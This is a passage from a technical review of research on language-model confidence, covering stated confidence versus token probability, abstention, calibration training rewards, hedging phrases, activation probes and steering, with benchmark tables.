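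The other four set-ups reasoned before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B, this time with reasoning switched on. Across four benchmarks, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But token probability no longer predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations where token probability was available, probably because a final answer's probability tends to be high after any long chain of reasoning. So a reasoning model's stated confidence may be the most useful signal available, even though it tracks commitment more closely than correctness.

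### Could abstention be a threshold on confidence?

A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right, so its ratings are perfectly calibrated. If the model withholds every answer rated 0.6, the ratings predict abstention with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, since both groups contain right and wrong answers. The gap is 0.30, larger than any for the models without reasoning, and it arises only because the model applies a threshold to a good estimate.

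Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing what the signals share. A straight line predicts each rating from the token probability, and the residual is the part of the rating that the line fails to predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities, the argument goes, the residual would be noise and predict nothing. If it also contained a component tied to commitment, the residual would predict abstention but not correctness. The same procedure in reverse gives the residual of token probability. These are the average AUROCs over the eight combinations without reasoning, using the labelled scale:

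| Signal after removing the shared part | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The residual of stated confidence predicted abstention in all eight combinations. Its AUROC for predicting correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, and in several combinations the answers with lower residual confidence were more often right. This is strong evidence against the version of the rival explanation in which stated confidence reflects evidence of correctness that token probability misses. The two residuals did not differ reliably in how well they predicted abstention (p = 0.23), so the clear difference between the signals is in how well they predict correctness.

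Random noise could produce the same pattern, which weakens the argument. Suppose a rating is a correctness estimate plus random noise, and the model abstains whenever the rating falls below a threshold. A rating that happens to come out low then leads to abstention, so the residual would predict abstention without predicting correctness, as in the table. The rival explanation predicts an uninformative residual only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. The analysis therefore shows that part of stated confidence predicts the later decision but not correctness. It cannot show whether that part is a distinct commitment signal or an error shared by the rating and the decision. The difference hardly matters to someone relying on the number, because neither would help separate right answers from wrong ones.

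A probe on Gemma 4's activations right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe trained on correctness. Some difference is expected, because the decision is the network's own output, while correctness depends on facts outside it. The timing is more informative, since the decision probe reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the options and the answer. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after that point. The answers also fell into two fairly distinct clusters along the probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

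To test for a causal effect, the study computed a stated-confidence direction by taking the difference in average activations between the 100 answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 100 with the lowest. It computed a token-probability direction the same way, then removed that component from the stated-confidence direction. Shifting Gemma 4's activations toward low confidence along the remaining direction, at the moment of decision, made it abstain more often on 200 other questions. Shifting them toward high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

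Activity specific to stated confidence can therefore influence the decision to abstain. But steering along a direction that encoded a mistaken estimate of correctness would have the same effect, so the steering result doesn't show whether the shared component represents commitment or error. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also shifted abstention. The causal result comes from only one model, because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

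In experiments that contradict a model's answer, a rise in stated confidence is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have become more likely to keep its answer without having better evidence for it.

### Frontier models on ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of current commercial models. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. A quarter of the questions require spatial reasoning, a quarter require precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask about things a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

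The prompt asks for one of four options and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess. The main measure is the Brier score. Replies without a usable answer count as a random choice at 25%. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would have an expected score of

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875,

which serves as the random baseline. The last column of the table is an additional comparison, calculated here from the published accuracies. It gives the score that each model would get by stating its own overall accuracy, a, for every answer, which works out at a(1 − a).

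| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score at fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
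| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
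| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The last five models did worse than the random baseline, although they answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly. The baseline does well because random guesses on four-option questions are mostly wrong, and a guesser who states 25% confidence loses few points on each wrong guess. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score 0.22, which is worse than the guesser.

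Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better by varying their stated confidence than they would have with a fixed value. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite far worse. Flash-Lite's reliability diagram showed little relation between stated confidence and accuracy, and nearly all its ratings were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

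Newer models mostly did better, but Flash-Lite, one of the most recent, was an exception. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and high effort did not improve it further. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, did about as well as the two best models.

A model can score well on this test by recognising which kind of question it faces, without judging each answer individually, because the questions include calculations that most models solve and facts that none could know. On questions about the unknowable facts, models tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed correctly more often than that.

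On open-ended trivia, stated confidence can appear to separate right answers from wrong ones much better than in Kumaran's experiment. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence in the same reply, and measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, respectively. Their test had only 99 questions, of which DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong, so a few different answers could change the figures considerably. The questions were also easier than Kumaran's, on which models without reasoning never exceeded 65% accuracy.

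Automatic marking lowered measured accuracy by counting several right answers as wrong. Manual checks raised it from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Counting high-confidence right answers as errors makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Meyer and colleagues then reworded the confidence question while keeping the answers fixed. One version asked for the probability of being wrong. The ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

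### Why reasoning models state the same high numbers

Reasoning models tend to state one of a few high confidence values, whether or not their answer is right. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and high values were also dominant among the wrong answers. The usual reinforcement learning for such models does little to correct this, because it makes replies with the right final answer more probable and the stated confidence has no direct effect on the reward. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, this training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, and raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 on general questions.

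Several research groups therefore add a reward for calibration. The method called RLCR uses the Brier score:

R = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated at 0.95 earns 0.998. A wrong one loses 0.90 at that confidence but only 0.04 at a confidence of 0.2. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c = p. Take an answer with a 40% chance of being right: stating 0.95 costs 0.54 on average, and stating 0.4 costs 0.24.

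But the model can only learn from numbers that it actually states. Wang and colleagues show that training changes the logit of each possible number in proportion to

π(u − ū),

where π is the probability that the model states that number, u is the number's expected reward and ū is the average over all the numbers. In the example, suppose that the model states 0.95 in 98% of its replies and 0.4 in the other 2%. The push towards 0.4 is then 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.006. If it stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.076, almost 13 times as strong. The rarer the better number, the more slowly the model learns to use it. This explains why the cluster persists through training, though not how it arose.

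RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error, but largely by shifting probability among a few confidence values that the model stated often. Confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier mathematics benchmark, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each training question 50 times, which gives a success rate q, and each reply then receives a target confidence halfway between q and its own result z:

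c* = 0.5q + 0.5z

If 20 of the 50 replies are right, q is 0.4, so right replies get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, which keeps the average target at 0.4. Training uses equal numbers of replies for each target value so that the model practises stating the whole range of confidence levels. It learns to state confidence from all the replies, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones so that it doesn't copy faulty solutions.

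The table gives results for Qwen3-8B under five calibration rewards, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. Each arrow points from the result without the fine-tuning stage to the result with it.

| Reinforcement learning | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
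| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Four of the five rewards improved both calibration and discrimination on mathematics even without the extra stage, and adding it helped in every case. The training problems were all mathematical, so the gains carry over only partly to general questions, where the best ECE is still 0.17 and no AUROC exceeds 0.74. The results also come from the researchers' own runs of other groups' methods, mostly on one small model.

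If Kumaran is right about what stated confidence contains, such rewards address a real fault, because they favor confidence that reflects correctness rather than commitment. But Kumaran suggests that training may have to change not only the stated confidence but also the model's internal state after it answers, which both the rating and the decision to abstain seem to depend on.

### Whether hedging phrases match internal confidence

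Chatbots express doubt more often in words, such as "I think" or "it is likely", than in numbers. People interpret these phrases differently, and a model could use them in its own way and still be informative. If a model always used "perhaps" when its confidence was about 0.8, readers could learn to interpret the word that way.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this weaker kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate the confidence behind a sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence. A phrase's value is the average confidence of all sentences that contain it. If "I think" appeared in two sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, its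 value would be 0.7. Sentences without a hedge formed a separate category.

Within one set of questions, a phrase's value predicted the confidence behind new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. With values from a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29; for GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In most models, the same phrase also tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" can indicate more confidence on an easy quiz than on a hard one.

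The phrases also had similar values. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the confidence behind individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1. Their order seemed more stable. In most models, the rank correlation between different sets of questions was at least 0.68, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Much of that stability came from the sentences without a hedge, as these five models show:

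| Model | Error, same questions set | Error, different set | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses. But the hedge is informative only about how consistently the model would repeat the claim, so a misconception stated without a hedge would count as faithful if the model always repeated it.

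Another approach is to correct the phrases after the model has written them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, first estimate how confident a reply sounds, as a spread of values because readers differ. They then adjust the average, μ, with a curve fitted to questions with known answers:

logit(μ′) = w · logit(μ) + b, where logit(μ) = log(μ / (1 − μ))

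With w = 0.5 and b = 0, for instance, a reply that sounds 90% sure gets a corrected value of 75%. The system looks up hedging phrases that convey about 75% confidence, and a language model rewrites the reply with them. The starting estimate can also come from token probabilities or repeated samples instead of the reply's wording.

Yeh and colleagues tested five families of models on three benchmarks and report that calibration improved by up to 58% on questions of the kind used to fit the curve. A second measure, of how far readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth, improved by up to 66%. However, language models supplied the confidence values in the list of phrases, so the rewritten replies may sound more or less certain to human readers than intended.

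## What activations reveal about whether an answer is right

A model's stated confidence depends on how the model puts its internal state into words. A correctness probe avoids this dependence by using the activations to predict whether an answer is right.

### Building a correctness probe

To build a probe, researchers collect a model's answers and label each one right or wrong. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations at a chosen layer and token position, such as the last token of the question or the first token of the answer, and test it on questions outside its training set.

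The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. The further h lies along that direction, the higher the probe's estimate that the answer is right. The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers at each position, so a probe there has 5,376 weights. With so many weights, a probe can fit a small training set perfectly by coincidence, so the test on new questions is essential. A simpler method finds the direction by subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) does this with only fifty labelled examples.

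What a probe learns depends on how researchers define the labels. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) collects six answers to each question and labels the question by whether any of them is correct. This label indicates whether the model can reach a correct answer under those sampling settings, not whether it knows the fact or recognises its own error.

### The logit lens and the parametric knowledge score

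Raw activations are hard to interpret, so some researchers first translate them into words. A model normally converts its residual stream into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion, and then the softmax, at an earlier layer. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. After "The capital of Hungary is", an early layer might spread the probability over many tokens and a later one might put most of it on "Budapest". A variant called the tuned lens adds a learned adjustment at each layer.

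The parametric knowledge score (PKS) uses the lens to measure how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. These layers are where much factual knowledge is thought to be stored. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, take the score from earlier work and define it for layer ℓ as

PKS(ℓ) = JSD(q(x_before), q(x_after)),

where x_before and x_after are the activations on either side of the feed-forward layer and q is the distribution that the logit lens gives for them. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

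JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), with M = ½(P + Q)

H is the entropy. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the lens gives Budapest and Vienna probabilities of 0.5 each before the feed-forward layer, and 0.9 and 0.1 after it, the average distribution M is 0.7 and 0.3, and the PKS is 0.611 − 0.347 − 0.163, or about 0.10.

If the layer had instead moved the probabilities to 0.1 for Budapest and 0.9 for Vienna, the PKS would be the same. The score measures the size of a change, but not which answer the change favours or whether that answer is right. Liu and colleagues reason that a model which draws more on its stored knowledge should be more confident in its answer, so PKS might predict correctness, but this has to be tested.

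### Predicting correctness without any context

Liu and colleagues ran this test on six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using 6,557 TriviaQA questions and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One version used PKS values from every layer. Another used four features from the logit lens, also at every layer:

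- the entropy of the distribution
- the rank of the token that the model eventually produced
- whether that token was among the most likely ones
- the negative log-probability of that token

For comparison, each model was shown its own answer and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the TriviaQA results. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, for instance calling every answer right when the model is usually right.

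| Model | Majority baseline | Accuracy, logit lens | AUROC, asking the model | AUROC, logit lens | AUROC, PKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

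The study's main result is that a simple classifier can predict whether an answer is correct with about 75% accuracy. The improvement over labeling every answer correct is much larger for some models than for others. For Gemma 2 9B, the lens classifier was 77% accurate, compared with 74% for labeling every answer correct. For Llama 2 13B, the gain was 19 percentage points.

The headline refers to classifiers that read the raw activations of the first answer token, without the lens. Their accuracy on TriviaQA ranged from 68% to 79%, and their AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.77, even with each model's best layer. AUROC is the better measure here because a classifier can't raise it by always predicting the more common outcome.

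Asking a model for its confidence sometimes worked about as well as using the lens. For Llama 3 8B, asking gave slightly higher accuracy and an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.790 for the lens. For Gemma 2 9B, asking before the model answered gave an AUROC of 0.742, against 0.747 for the lens. On MMLU, however, asking gave AUROCs of 0.63 or less, while the lens reached 0.71 to 0.94.

Part of the lens's success comes from ordinary token probabilities. At the final layer, the lens reproduces the model's output distribution, and the most important features were that layer's entropy and the negative log-probability it gave to the chosen token. Classifiers restricted to the earlier layers still did better than those restricted to the final one, so the earlier layers probably add something. But they also supply many more features, which may explain some of the difference.

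PKS predicted correctness fairly well on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77, but on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge exam, it did little better than chance, at 0.54 to 0.56. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may work only for open-ended questions. When the answer is a single letter, the change in the next-token distribution may have more to do with choosing among A, B, C and D than with recalling the fact. The MMLU result makes it harder to treat PKS as a general measure of confidence in stored knowledge.

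### A probe on a forecasting model

A probe can also be better calibrated than stated confidence without being better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The model reads a question and usually several retrieved articles, reasons, then gives an answer and a probability. The researchers work at Eternis, which built the model, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, so independent replication would be valuable.

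The probe combines activations from the whole text by computing products of learned features at every token and averaging them, which captures how the features vary together. The researchers chose a probe at layer 21 after trying all 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and several positions. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts.

The probe and the stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. The probe also had the lower ECE on sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and on a set drawn from Al Jazeera (0.140 against 0.178), though an ECE of 0.140 is not good calibration.

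The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong, while the stated probabilities were used without correction. A correction curve fitted to the same labels could map 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44, lowering the ECE without changing the ranking. Since the two rankings were already equally good, the result doesn't show that the activations held more information about correctness than the stated probabilities did.

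The same study's other tests are stronger evidence that activations contain information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out. Probes had higher AUROCs than stated confidence in two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.768 vs. 0.669) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.783 vs. 0.691). Some of these probes may have benefited from reasoning text that already contained an answer or a probability. Without those cases, the probes' advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

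For mathematics, the researchers trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on 580 attempts at competition problems. In the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, against 0.752 for token probability. In a version trained with DCPO, one of the calibration rewards that Wang and colleagues tested, the probe still ranked answers better than token probability (0.929 against 0.865). But here the researchers did fit a correction curve to the stated confidence, which then had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

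### Signals that predict error correction

The model's activations at the line break after an answer influence its stated confidence and also predict whether it will reject that answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rate its confidence. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct. The model replied Y or N, then gave a second answer.

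Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When asked to check its answers, the model accepted 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers trained probes to predict this Y or N verdict from the activations at the line break before the request to check. At layer 30, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was actually correct. Among wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the combination reached 0.715.

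These very high values measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not the truth. They show that the verdict is largely settled before anyone asks for it, but even a perfect predictor of the verdict would mark 68% of the errors as correct.

Predicting which errors the model would fix was much harder. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones were right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's outward signals, including the strength of its Y or N, did no better than chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROCs were 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the outward signals. So the activations contain some information about whether a correction will succeed, but too little to rely on for any single answer.

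When the wrong answers came from GPT-4o instead, the probe predicted successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. That task is probably easier because Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly, so a probe mainly needs to detect whether Gemma already knows the answer.

### Directions for ambiguity

Uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question, such as "Where is the bank?", where "bank" could mean the side of a river or a building. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for activation directions that represent ambiguity. They used 907 training pairs of ambiguous and clear sentences, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". For each of four types of ambiguity, they subtracted the clear sentence's activations from the ambiguous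 sentence's and averaged the differences.

Adding such a direction to the activations made models somewhat more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous, with a larger effect on sentences that really were. But this steering improved calibration only sporadically. The researchers therefore developed a fine-tuning method, DART, which restricts how training may change the activations. For each training example, the loss is

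L = (1 − λ) · L_task + λ · ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

L_task is the ordinary log loss, h₀ and h are the activations before and after the change, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the ambiguity directions. The second term penalises the rest of the change. The weight λ is the model's probability for the correct answer, so the penalty is strongest on questions the model already answers well.

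The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of which can be interpreted in several ways. Confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The calibration error is a version of ECE that does not use bins, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
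| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for over 90% of the improvement. The ambiguity directions add a further improvement that random directions don't, but they also lower F1 somewhat. Nikas and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove they found a representation of ambiguity, and they did not compare their directions with directions for difficulty or general uncertainty. Gains were also generally smaller for stated confidence than for token-probability confidence.

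### Does a probe assess the answer or the question?

A probe that had learned only which questions are hard would still predict correctness. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a score based only on difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83, as high as those of most probes described here.

A model's activations can help predict whether it will be right before it starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after the question and before the first answer token. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Sarfati and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, so the forecaster's later reasoning added little. Their probes may partly detect whether the articles contain the answer, because the model was right on 86%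 to 94% of questions when the articles contained it and on 26% to 33% when they didn't.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found something similar in mathematics. After only eight tokens of reasoning, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC above 0.80, compared with 0.59 for entropy and length together. Eight tokens contain hardly any of the solution, so the probe was probably using the difficulty of the problem.

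Topic can mislead a probe in the same way. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a probe that learns to predict failure for every question about a person's field of work. Because it relies only on the question's topic, it would predict failure for a question about Abraham Lincoln's field even if the model knew the answer.

If a model's activations predict its correctness only because they reflect how difficult the question is, another model's activations should predict it just as well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this on full test sets. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations had only a small advantage over probes on a text-embedding model, and for two of three models they did about as well as probes on another language model. On mathematics they had no advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models*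 (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did, which it attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge. When the answers were removed from the input to take away that benefit, there was still little sign that either model had special knowledge of itself.

However, different questions may be hard for different models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether the difficulty signals in activations reflect what is hard for people, what is hard for the particular model, or both.

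The error-correction study offers the best evidence that activations can carry information beyond how difficult a question is. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question and counted the correct ones to estimate how reliably Gemma could retrieve the answer. They then compared the direction that predicts this reliability with the direction that predicts the Y or N verdict. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.007 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Reliability and the model's outward signals together predicted whether the model would change its answer with an AUROC of 0.919, and adding the probe's score raised this to 0.958. A classifier based on the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564. The probe therefore detected something about the particular answer, although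 it predicted the model's behaviour and not the answer's correctness.

### How well probes transfer to new data

A probe is useful in practice only if it works on questions unlike those in its training set. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on different tasks and found that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred successfully between tasks only when their directions were aligned. The paper calls most pairs nearly orthogonal, but a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, well short of 90. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every detector it tested did no better than chance on new kinds of data.

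A probe can even get true and false backwards when statements are negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, meaning they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem. High accuracy on data like the training set therefore can't show which layer holds a signal that works on other kinds of statements.

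Probes transferred better in other studies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements carried over well to question answering. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, trained on trivia, also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model contains both general and task-specific directions. A probe trained on one task may learn a task-specific direction, while training on several tasks together can recover a general one, even when probes for the separate tasks fail to transfer. This would explain most of the conflict between studies, and it suggests that how widely a probe works depends heavily on the variety of its training data.

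A probe can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Kumaran and colleagues' verdict probe fell to an AUROC of 0.587 when they trained it on trivia and tested it on judging how two sentences relate, but it reached 0.934 in the opposite direction. The probes for successful corrections were close to chance in both directions.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averaged values, which removed almost all of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at two later positions recovered nothing in any layer, although probes could predict the verdict from both. Deleting only the line break's activations had no effect,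 apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information. In their earlier work on stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues also found that correctness was readable at positions where steering had no effect.

The direction in activation space that best predicts correctness may also differ from the one that governs behaviour. In Kumaran's abstention experiment with Gemma 4, the direction for correctness and the direction for withholding an answer had a cosine similarity of −0.01. A model can therefore still give an answer when its activations contain evidence that the answer is wrong.

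Steering along a correctness direction sometimes changes what a model writes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, steering Qwen2-7B from one end of the tested range to the other had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 new questions, while random directions had no significant effect. The results are weaker for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), probes could read correctness from the activations of all six diffusion models for code tested, but they did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence, and steering produced no reliable gain.

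*Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested whether steering such models along the direction that predicted correctness changed their confidence in the answer they had already chosen, and whether it helped them find the right one. Pushing the activations towards "correct" slightly lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer, but did not measurably change accuracy or the probability of the true answer.

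## Whether contradicting text raises the probability of the stored answer

The claim that models grow more confident in their stored knowledge when a text contradicts it can mean two things. One is that the contradiction raises the probability of the stored answer, as when a model gives "Argentina" 0.70 after the bare question and 0.75 after a text that names Spain. The other is that the stored answers a model keeps despite the text are the ones it was more confident in before reading it. There is fairly good evidence that models tend to keep their more confident answers. Researchers have hardly tested whether contradiction makes an answer more probable, although some describe their results in words that suggest it does.

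### How selection can look like growing confidence

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions without any context. It gives 50 of its answers a probability of 0.9 and the other 50 a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.70. It then sees each question again with a text that contradicts its answer. It keeps 80% of the answers at 0.9 and 30% of those at 0.5, which makes 40 + 15 = 55 answers. Their average probability before the text was

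(40 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.5) / 55 = 0.79.

No answer's probability has risen; the kept answers average higher than the full set only because most of the lower-probability answers have dropped out. This selection effect can hide a fall in probability. If the text lowered every stored answer's probability by 0.05, the 55 kept answers would still average 0.74, above the full set's original average of 0.70.

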